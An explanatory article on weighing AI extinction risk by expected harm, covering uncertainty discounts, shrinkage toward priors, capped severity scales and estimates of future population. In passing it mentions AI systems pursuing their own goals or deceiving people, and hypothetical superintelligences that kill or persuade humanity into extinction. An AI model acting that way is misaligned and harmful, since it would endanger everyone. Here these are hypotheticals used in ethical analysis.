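# Weighing AI catastrophe by magnitude of harm as well as probability, and the "repugnant harm calculation" objection

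## Risk as probability multiplied by harm

Risk analysts commonly measure a danger by multiplying the probability of a harmful event by the amount of harm it would do. The result is contentious for artificial intelligence. Some researchers believe that AI systems more capable than people could kill everyone, and a harm that large gives a large product even when the probability is small. Two people can therefore agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is and still disagree about how much it matters, if one ranks dangers by likelihood and the other by the product.

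The word "risk" hides this difference because it has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists technical meanings including an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its expectation value, which is the probability multiplied by some measure of severity. Mathematicians had calculated expectation values since the 17th century, but risk analysts began calling them "risk" only with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of nuclear power plants. This is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines, and some analysts accept no other. The European Union's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk more loosely as a "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity, without specifying multiplication. In ordinary speech, "a 10% risk" is just a probability. It is safest to call the 10% the probability,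 and to call the probability multiplied by the severity the expected harm.

### Expected value and expected harm

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. On the walker's scale, staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected value of (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 10) = 4, so the walker should take it.

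If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now comes to (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 8) = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, and the advice is reversed. The advice therefore depends on how much worse one outcome is than another, as well as on which is worse.

Expected harm applies the same idea to one kind of bad event. It is the probability of the event multiplied by the average harm if it happens. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write it as:

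E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E]

In the equation E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E], L is the loss, whose size nobody knows in advance. E before a square bracket means "the expected value of", so E[L] is the expected loss. Elsewhere, E is the harmful event, and P(E) is its probability. The vertical bar means "given that", so E[L | E] is the average loss across all the ways the event could go if it happens. The equation assumes that the loss is never negative, that its average is finite, and that it is zero when E does not happen. The analyst has to add any losses that occur without E.

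An invented example shows why that last condition matters. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone uses AI to build and release an engineered virus. A release has a 5% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people and a 95% chance of killing 1 billion. The average loss given a release is (0.05 × 8.2 billion) + (0.95 × 1 billion) = 1.36 billion deaths, so the expected harm is 2% of that, or 27.2 million deaths. An analyst who defines E as extinction, rather than the release of a virus, gets a probability of 0.1%, a loss of 8.2 billion and an expected harm of 8.2 million. This leaves out the 19 million expected deaths from releases that leave survivors. Either definition of E works if the analyst adds back the losses it excludes.

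It is also easy to multiply the probability of one event by the harm of another. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the example of a medical chatbot with a 1% chance of giving incorrect advice and an average liability claim of $500,000, and multiplies the two to get an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation. That is right only if every piece of incorrect advice leads to a claim. If one in fifty does, incorrect advice costs $10,000 on average, and the expected cost per consultation is $100.

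Some analysts break the harm down further. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, a sceptical blog post, multiplies the probability of a hazard by exposure (the value of what could be lost) and by its vulnerability to the hazard. Benthall grants that the exposure is enormous, since it could include all human life until the sun burns out, but thinks vulnerability needs far more study than it gets, because humanity is diverse and resilient. The virus example supports this point. The one-in-20 figure is the vulnerability, and if it were one in two, the expected harm would rise from 27 million deaths to 92 million.

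### Existential catastrophe and credence

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why extinction alone is too narrow a definition. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a small population that lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation, and a totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Sienicki and Sienicki add permanent disempowerment, in which people may remain numerous and even prosperous but no longer have any meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. Greaves also points out that extinction has to be premature to count, since the heat death of the universe would eventually end humanity anyway.

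Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe as any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Under that definition, if an AI-assisted dictatorship had just taken over the world, nobody could be certain that an existential catastrophe had happened, because the regime might still fall. Greaves then develops a definition based on the loss of *expected* value, which people could apply at the time. Under both definitions, the probability of existential catastrophe depends on a prior judgement about which outcomes are bad enough to include.

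The unit of loss also matters. If L counts deaths, a permanent dictatorship that kills nobody scores zero, however much of the future it destroys. Sienicki and Sienicki state that their equation separates likelihood from severity without assigning a value to either.

An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from records, but there are no records of AI causing human extinction, so P(E) has to be a credence, meaning a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. A person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe is called their P(doom). Some public estimates cover extinction alone. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gives "more than 10%" within ten years, from an Anthropic safety researcher, and *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) gives "about a 50% chance".

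### How the two rankings come apart

Take two more invented risks over the next decade. One is a failure of AI systems in hospitals. The other is extinction.

| Risk | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital failure | 30% | 20,000 | 6,000 |
| Extinction | 0.1% | 8.2 billion | 8.2 million |

The hospital failure is 300 times as probable as extinction, but the expected harm from extinction is nearly 1,400 times as great.

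The second ranking is hard to overturn by arguing about the probability. The hospital failure would rank first only if the chance of extinction were below about one in 1.4 million. Someone who thinks 0.1% is too high by a factor of a hundred should still put extinction first, if expected deaths are the right measure. This robustness is much of the reason multiplying probability by harm appeals to people who worry about AI, but it also makes others suspicious of the method. Pascal's mugging is an extreme case, a thought experiment in which a vast but wildly improbable promise dominates the calculation.

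### Gowers's calculation

In October 2026 the mathematician Timothy Gowers multiplied probability by harm to justify joining the scientific advisory panel of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, was setting up the institute and had asked him to join. Gowers accepted although he wasn't sure how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) wrote that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, then "the expected number of lives saved is over eight million".

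If the probability of extinction is p before the work, the expected number of deaths is p × 8.2 billion, using the world population that the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects for July 2026. The work lowers this to (p − 0.001) × 8.2 billion, a reduction of 0.001 × 8.2 billion, or 8.2 million expected deaths. With the 8.3 billion people in IPS's *Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (2026), the reduction is 8.3 million.

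The "0.1%" has to mean 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. If it meant a thousandth of the existing risk, a 10% risk would fall only to 9.99%, and the expected number of lives saved would be 820,000.

The 8.2 million is an average, equivalent to a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 8.2 billion people. The work either makes the difference between extinction and survival, and so saves everyone, or it saves nobody. The figure also depends slightly on the date. The Census Bureau projects 9 billion people by 2039, so the same reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that year would save an average of 9 million lives. Gowers's figure counts only people alive when the catastrophe comes and leaves out later generations who would never be born.

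### The level of a risk and the reduction

p drops out of Gowers's calculation. The expected saving is 8.2 million whether the work takes the probability from 50% to 49.9% or from 0.2% to 0.1%. This is why Gowers could make the argument while remaining, in his own words, "far too uncertain" to push any particular view of how large the danger is. The level of a risk tells people how bad their situation is, but what an action is worth depends on the reduction it achieves. The level does set a ceiling, because nobody can take 0.1 percentage points off a risk of 0.05%.

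A programme against a smaller risk can be worth more than one against a larger risk. Suppose one threat to everyone's life has a probability of 20%, which the best available programme would lower by only 0.01 percentage points, and another has a probability of 1%, which a programme would cut in half. The first threat is much worse, but the programme against the second is worth fifty times as much and should get the money if the two cost the same. Public argument about AI tends to focus on the level of risk, but a high P(doom) does not by itself show that any particular piece of safety work is worth funding. Gowers's claim is conditional, and the post does not estimate the probability of mathematicians achieving the 0.1%.

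The size of the reduction is also the hardest number to check. In the table above, a repair that halves the chance of the hospital failure saves 3,000 lives in expectation. Work to prevent extinction would save as many by lowering the probability by about one part in 2.7 million, and no experiment could detect a change that small.

An action can change both the probability and the severity of a catastrophe, so looking at one factor alone can mislead. Sienicki and Sienicki make a version of this point about recovery, arguing that when a measure mostly prevents recoverable catastrophes, the remaining ones look worse on average even though total risk has fallen. In the virus example, suppose a screening programme stops half of the releases that would have left survivors and none of the others. The average death toll of a release rises from 1.36 billion to about 1.69 billion, but the programme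 has still helped. Its benefit is measured by the fall in expected harm, the product of probability and death toll, from 27.2 million to 17.7 million.

### Why multiply at all

The simplest argument for multiplying probability by harm applies to repeated risks. If one house in 500 burns down each year and a fire costs $300,000, the expected loss per house is $600. An insurer with 100,000 policies can plan for about 200 fires and $60 million in claims, and covers them by charging somewhat more than $600 a house. This works because, by the law of large numbers, the average result over many independent trials is very likely to be close to the expected value. The householder has only one house, and buys the policy because losing it would hurt far more than 500 times as much as losing $600. The householder is multiplying probability by utility, a measure of how good or bad an outcome is, which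 need not rise in proportion to money.

The repetition argument applies poorly to extinction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, many choices come up only once or a few times, and the argument assumes that the result of one trial does not change the value of the others. After extinction there are no other trials. The consistency arguments don't rely on repetition. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences between gambles obey certain axioms (one is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) chooses as if maximising expected utility. Leonard Savage derived the probabilities from preferences too. Whether rationality requires the axioms is still in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility the prevailing view but describes four major challenges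 to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Even someone who accepts every axiom need not measure harm by expected deaths, because that measure also assumes that each death counts the same. A person can think the last billion deaths worse than the first billion, because nobody survives them, without breaking any of the axioms.

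One complaint about multiplying probability by harm is that an analyst who discounts a catastrophic harm because its probability is poorly known may end up with a number small enough to ignore. The opposite complaint is that a single speculative harm, if someone assumes it is large enough, outweighs all the harms known to be happening now.

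## The objection: how discounting for uncertainty can dismiss a catastrophe

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. A vaccination drive will certainly save 1,000 lives. A research programme on AI safety has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of lowering the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000. On average, the research lowers it by 1 in a million, which is worth 8,000 lives in a world of about 8 billion people. Multiplying probability by harm favours the research by eight to one. But an official who finds the 8,000 too uncertain and cuts it to a tenth gets 800, and so funds the vaccinations.

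The official has applied an uncertainty discount, a further reduction in a harm because its probability is poorly known. The "repugnant harm calculation" objection holds that discounts of this kind dismiss catastrophes too easily. It runs as follows:

1. Some analysts multiply the probability of a harm by its size, and then reduce the product again if the probability is poorly known.
2. The probability of extinction from AI is poorly known, while many smaller harms are certain or well measured.
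3. A large enough discount therefore ranks a certain small harm above a real chance of everyone dying, even when the chance of extinction has the greater expected harm.
4. That ranking is unacceptable.
5. So analysts should not discount harms for uncertainty.

Step 3 is arithmetic, since any discount that leaves less than an eighth of the 8,000 reverses the ranking in the example. Step 4 is harder to assess than it looks, because the government is choosing between saving 1,000 lives for certain and cutting the probability of extinction by one in a million. Described this way, choosing the vaccinations is easier to defend, and some people would choose them because they think it is acceptable to ignore probabilities that small. Step 5 goes further than the earlier steps support. They show that a discount can be too steep, but halving the 8,000 would still leave the research well ahead.

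### Where the objection comes from

The phrase "repugnant harm calculation" has no known author. The adjective recalls the "repugnant conclusion", the philosopher Derek Parfit's name for a puzzle about population size, but the objection doesn't depend on that puzzle. The phrase doesn't appear in *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024), a bioethics paper about how much weight AI extinction risk deserves. Jecker and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint, that the risk gets "disproportionate weight" because it grabs headlines. They imagine a defender replying that the odds are uncertain but the hazard is grave, and they answer by asking what the odds are, since there are no statistics as there are for asteroid strikes. They are right that the statistics don't exist, but that doesn't make the probability low, and the paper gives no figure of its own.

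The paper drew several replies in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. In *A Sleight of Hand* (2024), Tumilty objects that longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, let "abstract (and uncertain) benefits" for future people outweigh concrete harms to people alive now. The titles of Corsico's *Existential Risk and the Justice Turn in Bioethics* (2024) and *Stoking fears of AI X-Risk (while forgetting justice here and now)* (2024) both mention justice. Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* similarly contrasts the "certain gains" of helping people now with the "conjectural risks" that future generations face.

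These writers conflate two reasons for caring less about extinction, that its victims live in the future and that it may never happen. Only the second applies to the example above, because the 8,000 lives belong to people alive today.

*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) is the closest published statement of the objection. Price, a philosopher, was answering a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. Price's rule is that the more disastrous a potential failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms send many healthy people for heart tests because missing a heart attack is so much worse than running a needless test. Criminal courts risk acquitting guilty people because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price argues that wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction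 would be worse than any other mistake, so the burden of proof falls on those who would dismiss it. Price takes no side on whether the scientists raising the alarm are right.

Price uses commercial aviation to suggest a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk from AI. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, there is roughly one accident per 10 million flights. Strictly multiplying probability by deaths would set a far lower limit. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle. If a shuttle carries seven people, holding expected deaths to the same level for 8 billion people would allow an extinction risk of only about 1 in 114 trillion. Price's rule is thus much weaker than a rule of maximising expected value, and people who distrust expected value can accept it. Under it, a risk above the limit deserves attention, but a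 government can't use the rule to decide how to divide its money between that risk and a certain harm.

### Best-guess rounding

The quickest way to dismiss a catastrophe is to plan only for the most likely outcome. In the example, there is a 90% chance that the research achieves nothing, so an official who plans this way would value it at zero, even if success meant saving everyone.

*Don't treat probabilities less than 0.5 as if they're 0*, an online forum post by MichaelDickens (2025), describes people making this mistake about AI. They give a loose argument that AI isn't dangerous and conclude that nobody should work on AI safety. If asked how confident they are, they might admit to a 30% chance of being wrong. MichaelDickens adds that almost everyone working on AI safety puts the chance of AI killing everyone below 50%, so those working on it are trying to prevent something they think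 probably won't happen.

It's often hard to tell whether a particular sceptic is rounding a small probability down to zero. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who told *El País* in 2024 that the claim that AI could destroy humanity was "very unlikely and speculative". Her reason was that a superintelligent system would care about human values, but she gave no number. "Very unlikely" could mean 5% (400 million expected deaths) or one in a billion (eight expected deaths). Someone who has thought about it and settled on one in a billion isn't rounding, so the objection doesn't apply to them. They disagree with people who worry about AI over the probability.

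Rounding can also exaggerate a danger. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong in turn, each with a 70% chance given the ones before. Someone who assumes the most likely outcome at each step concludes that the catastrophe will happen, but its probability is 0.7^5, or about 17%. Rounding understates the danger when there are many small risks. If there are ten independent dangers at 10% each, rounding predicts that none will happen, but the chance of at least one is about 65%. Rounding mostly leads people to dismiss the risk of extinction, because most people who worry about it put its probability below half.

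A person who only wants to predict correctly as often as possible should give their best guess. But a best guess is a bad basis for a decision when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other.

### The double discount

The official who arrived at 800 made a subtler mistake by counting the same doubt twice. The research would be worth 80,000 lives if it were sure to work, and its 90% chance of failure had already reduced that to 8,000. The official then multiplied by 0.1 again because the research might not work.

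A roulette example shows why this can't be right. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* considers a gambler who thinks there is a 50% chance that a wheel is fair and a 50% chance that it is rigged to always land on black. A fair American wheel lands on red 47.37% of the time, so the gambler's credence in red should be (0.5 × 0.4737) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.2368, which already accounts for the doubt about whether the wheel is fair.

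Suppose the gambler halves the credence in red because of the doubt about the wheel. That doubt applies to black and green too, so their credences should also be halved. The three credences then add up to 50% instead of 100%, even though the ball must land somewhere. The gambler can avoid this by cutting only red and giving the difference to black, but that amounts to claiming new evidence that the wheel is rigged.

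The same thing happens with extinction. An analyst who lowers its probability from 10% to 1% because nobody really knows must also raise the probability of survival from 90% to 99%. The analyst is then treating ignorance about AI as a reason to be nearly certain that people will survive it. If an argument for a 10% risk is unsound, the analyst still has to estimate the risk without it, and that estimate might be higher than 10%.

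It is easy to discount twice by accident when one person passes an estimate to another. A researcher reports a probability after allowing for the chance that the reasoning is wrong. A policy analyst sees how speculative the subject is, marks the estimate "low confidence" and scales it down. Neither has done anything unusual, but together they have discounted twice for the same uncertainty. The analyst can avoid this by checking whether the estimate already includes that allowance. If the researcher had reported 1 in 100,000 and meant "provided the research works", the analyst would need to multiply by the 10% chance that it works.

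Lowering the estimate is legitimate when a new doubt adds an outcome that the earlier calculation left out. Suppose the analyst notices that the research might backfire by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner. If there is a 5% chance that it raises the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, an 85% chance that it does nothing and a 10% chance that it helps as before, the average benefit falls from 8,000 lives to 4,000. If the chance of backfiring is also 10%, the average benefit is zero.

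### Capped severity scales

A calculation can also understate how much harm a catastrophe would do. Many risk assessments grade severity from 1 to 5 and give a 5 to everything above some threshold. An event that kills everyone then scores the same as one that kills a small fraction of 1% of people.

The largest recent ranking of AI risks works this way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times, anonymously, and see one another's answers between rounds. The project, based partly at MIT, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems pursuing their own goals. Each expert rated only risks in their own field, so the number of raters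 per risk varied from 34 to 163.

For each risk, the experts spread 100 points across five grades of severity to show how likely they thought each grade was over the next five years. The grades covered ten areas of harm, including deaths, money, privacy and democracy, and MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the scale, told experts to use the highest grade that applied. These are the levels for two of the ten areas:

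| Grade | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

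The experts estimated that if organisations and governments carried on as they were, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic grade. The highest estimates were for dangerous capabilities (21.5%), meaning AI systems able to cause mass harm through abilities such as designing weapons or deceiving people, and for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). In a scenario with "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the experts still put five risks above 10% and every risk at 5% or more.

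None of these figures is a probability of extinction. The top grade covers anything from just over a million deaths to 8 billion, an 8,000-fold range. It also includes a $100 billion loss that kills nobody, "authoritarian lock-in" and a total surveillance state. In the scenario with pragmatic efforts, dangerous capabilities and environmental harm both come out at 12%, though the experts may have had very different disasters in mind for the two.

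A hypothetical comparison shows how much harm a cap can leave out of a score. Two risks each have a 20% chance of reaching grade 5 and are identical in the lower grades. At grade 5, the first would always kill a million people, so its expected deaths are 200,000. The second would usually kill a million too, but one time in twenty it would kill everyone. This gives it a 1% chance of causing extinction and raises its expected deaths to about 80 million, 400 times as many, but both risks get the same score.

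Averaging the grades makes this worse. Saeri and colleagues rank risks by their mean grade, which puts dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks in a tie for first at 3.49. In a mean, the step from grade 4 to grade 5 counts the same as the step from grade 1 to grade 2. A risk certain to kill 100,000 people would score 4. One with a 90% chance of doing negligible harm and a 10% chance of killing everyone would score 1.4, although its expected death toll is 8,000 times as high.

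Saeri and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They warn that the descriptions at each grade might not be equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in may belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also compare their results with forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths and produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. A 0.35% chance of at least 800 million deaths means at least 2.8 million expected deaths, while a 21.5% chance of a million or more guarantees only 215,000, even if every catastrophe in the top grade kills people. The higher threshold probably explains only part of the gap in probabilities, because the tournaments also used forecasters, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists in a danger often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

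A cap matters little when the question is whether a risk is tolerable. Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years intolerable, and a million deaths is bad enough to justify action without knowing how many more could die. The cap matters when the ranking is used to decide which risk should get the next million dollars. An analyst could fix much of the problem by adding grades for 100 million deaths and for extinction. Experts would then have to estimate rarer events, though, and they already disagreed most about the catastrophic end of the scale.

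### Pulling noisy estimates towards a prior

The best defence of discounting starts from the fact that rough estimates are often wrong, and the most impressive ones are especially likely to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example with three options that are all truly worth zero. An analyst estimates each one with a typical error of 1, too high as often as too low. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed by that much. With 24 such options, the average disappointment rises to about 1.95. Luke Muehlhauser stresses in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* that this happens even when each estimate is unbiased, because choosing the highest tends to select one that is too high.

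Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew a similar lesson in an essay on why donors can't take expected value estimates literally. *My notes on why we can’t take expected value estimates* summarises his argument as being that any method that relies on rough estimates is flawed unless it prefers "better-grounded estimates over shakier estimates". Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) points out that Karnofsky never mentioned the optimizer's curse directly, but the remedy is the same. The analyst starts from a prior, which is what it was reasonable to expect before seeing the estimate, and moves towards the estimate by an amount that depends on how reliable it is. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can learn the prior from a whole group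 of options.

The calculation is simple if both the prior and the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let the prior have mean m and standard deviation s, and let the estimate x have an error with standard deviation e. The revised estimate is:

m + k(x − m), where k = s² / (s² + e²)

The fraction k measures how far to move from the prior towards the estimate. It is close to 1 when the estimate is precise and close to 0 when the estimate is very noisy. Statisticians call the movement of the estimate towards the prior "shrinkage".

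Suppose programmes that cost as much as the AI research save about 500 lives on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000. Suppose also that the 8,000 is a model's raw estimate, with a standard error of 4,000. It estimates the average number of lives saved that a perfectly informed analyst would calculate. Then k is 1,000² / (1,000² + 4,000²), or 1/17. The revised estimate is 500 + 7,500/17, or about 941 lives, which is fewer than the 1,000 that the vaccination drive is certain to save.

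A reasonable calculation can therefore produce the ranking that is unacceptable according to step 4 of the objection. How much the estimate shrinks depends on the quality of the evidence. If the standard error were 1,000 instead of 4,000, the revised estimate would be 4,250 and the research would rank higher by a wide margin.

Shrinkage doesn't always lower a number. If the same model's estimate of the research's value had been zero, with the same error of 4,000, the formula would raise it to 471. Shaky arguments deserve equal suspicion whether the conclusion is that a programme is useless or wonderful, so an official who only lowers speculative figures is not following Karnofsky's reasoning.

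### Heavy-tailed priors

Much of the cut from 8,000 to 941 comes from the shape of the prior. On a bell curve with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 1,000, a programme worth 8,000 lives is 7.5 standard deviations above average. Fewer than one programme in 30 trillion would be that good, so the analyst had all but ruled out the estimate before seeing it. Many things people care about have heavier tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than a bell curve allows. For example, a few wars and pandemics account for a large share of all deaths from such events.

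A small change to the prior makes a large difference. Suppose the analyst thinks that 99% of programmes follow the original bell curve, but that 1% come from a much wider one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 20,000. The table compares the revised estimates:

| Raw estimate | Standard error | Revised, normal prior | Revised, heavier-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 4,000 | 941 | 1,008 |
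| 16,000 | 4,000 | 1,412 | about 10,400 |
| 80,000 | 40,000 | 550 | 759 |

In the top row, a 1% chance that the research belongs to an unusual class is just enough to rank it above the vaccinations again. In the middle row, the estimate is so far from what an ordinary programme could plausibly produce that the analyst concludes the research is probably exceptional and keeps most of the 16,000.

In the bottom row, the error grows with the claim. The raw estimate is ten times as large as in the top row, but the revised figure is smaller under both priors. This appeals to anyone who wants protection from Pascal's mugging, because wilder promises get less weight. But it also means that a larger catastrophe can count for less simply because it is harder to estimate, which is very close to the objection.

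That result depends on the prior too. Suppose instead that the analyst works on a logarithmic scale, where a typical programme saves 500 lives, and the spread of programmes and the error in the estimate are each a factor of ten (a standard deviation of 1 in the base-10 logarithm). An estimate of 8,000 then gives a revised average of about 7,500, and an estimate of 80,000 gives about 23,800. Making the estimate ten times as large now roughly triples the revised average.

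The choice between these priors determines whether the research or the vaccinations should get the money, and analysts have no record of past attempts to prevent extinction to help them choose. They can look at other research programmes, but have to judge how similar those are. Karnofsky thought the proper adjustment was usually too hard to write down as a formula, and advised donors against relying entirely on explicit calculations.

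### Errors and sound discounts

Whether the official was wrong to cut the estimate from 8,000 to 800 depends on where the 8,000 came from. If the 10% chance of success already reflected how often research of this kind works, the official discounted twice for the same uncertainty. If the 8,000 came from a model that left out the record of similar programmes, some reduction was warranted. Under the normal prior, the right cut is almost the same size as the official's, leaving 12% of the original figure instead of 10%.

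The objection therefore fails as an argument against all discounting, because step 4 rejects a ranking regardless of how anyone reached it. It succeeds against rounding to a best guess when some possible mistakes are much worse than others, against discounting twice for the same uncertainty, and against using capped scales to choose between a disaster and an extinction. A sound discount needs evidence, such as the record of comparable programmes, and should shrink as the estimate becomes more reliable.

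## How large a harm extinction is taken to be

The figure of 8,000 lives in the government's choice between AI safety and vaccinations counts only people alive today. Many people who worry about extinction think this greatly understates the harm because it leaves out everyone who would have lived later. Including those people multiplies the harm by about four on one way of counting and by more than 10^40 on another.

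### People alive today

If extinction came this year, it would cut short 8.2 billion lives. An analyst can also count the years of life lost, since someone who dies at 9 usually loses more years than someone who dies at 90. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), a working paper on how soon to build AI far more capable than people, puts the average remaining life at 40 years, which makes the loss about 330 billion years. The choice of unit matters when comparing disasters that kill people of different ages. A pandemic that killed 100 million people with ten years left each would cause 1/82 as many deaths as extinction but only about 1/330 as many lost years of life.

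Dying in an extinction might also be worse than dying in an ordinary disaster. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls this the "no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis". People in trouble often comfort one another by saying it isn't the end of the world, but the last generation couldn't say that. Torres gives no figure for the extra suffering. Even if it made each death twice as bad, the total harm would only double, which is a small increase compared with the effect of counting future generations.

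### The last 1%

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. With today's population, the first war would kill about 8.1 billion people and leave 82 million alive. The second would kill those 82 million as well. By death toll alone, going from peace to the first war is 99 times as bad as going from the first war to the second. Parfit thought that killing the last 1% was much worse, because the survivors could have rebuilt civilisation and had descendants for a very long time.

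Parfit's view is right only if the absence of people is bad in itself, whatever caused it. Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and sorts views by what they imply about the state. On an equivalence view, the state doesn't matter, and extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths that bring it about. On a further-loss view, the absence of people is an additional harm. Pro-extinctionists think the absence of people would be better than their continued existence, though most agree that killing everyone would be terrible.

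Suppose a superintelligent AI persuaded everyone, with honest arguments, to stop having children, and humanity died out over 120 years. Torres expects equivalence theorists to have no objection, since nobody suffered or died early. Further-loss theorists would call it a colossal tragedy. If the AI instead killed everyone with drones or engineered viruses, both groups would condemn it, but equivalence theorists would count only the suffering and the 8.2 billion deaths as harm. Torres holds an equivalence view and doubts the arguments that AI will kill everyone, but still sees very strong reasons to prevent such a catastrophe.

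People who agree that extinction would be worse than the deaths alone can still disagree about how much worse. Some regret the art that would vanish or the scientific theories that nobody would finish, and those losses need not grow with the number of people who never exist. Someone who cares about them might think extinction two or ten times as bad as the deaths alone. The enormous figures come mainly from total utilitarianism, the theory that people should create as much wellbeing as possible, because it counts each additional happy life as an improvement.

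Extinction by AI also raises a question about who counts as human. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Torres points out that a superintelligent AI could meet that definition. A total utilitarian who believed the AI's existence was good enough might then see no further loss, even though the AI had killed 8.2 billion people.

### Estimates of the future population

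Bostrom's most cautious estimate, from 2013, assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and that each person lives for 100 years. That makes 10 million successive lifetimes for a billion people each, or 10^16 lives (10,000 trillion). Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point (10^−8) was worth at least 100 million lives.

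The philosopher Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, collects this estimate and several others:

| Estimate | Lives per century | Centuries | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, Earth only | 10^9 | 10^7 | 10^16 |
| MacAskill, Earth only | 10^10 | 5 × 10^6 | 5 × 10^16 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, solar system | 10^19 | 10^8 | 10^27 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, Milky Way | 10^25 | 10^11 | 10^36 |

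Bostrom's larger figures, which include software minds, reach 10^52 and even 10^58 lives. As Torres explains, the estimate of 10^58 assumes that people spread through the universe and build planet-sized computers, powered by structures that capture the energy of stars, to run simulations full of digital people. The estimate also depends on digital people being possible and having lives worth living.

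All these totals are estimates of how many lives could fit into a given space and time. Treating them as the harm of extinction means assuming that humanity would otherwise survive for the whole period and fill the available space. Thorstad accepts that more happy lives make the world better, but disputes the assumptions about survival and population.

### The simple model

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* starts from a model by the philosopher Toby Ord. Let v be the value of one century of human life, and let r be the probability of extinction in each century, which never changes. Nothing of value follows an extinction. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is:

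v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v, or four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Suppose that work on AI safety cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, a total of v/r. The work is therefore worth fr × v/r, which is fv.

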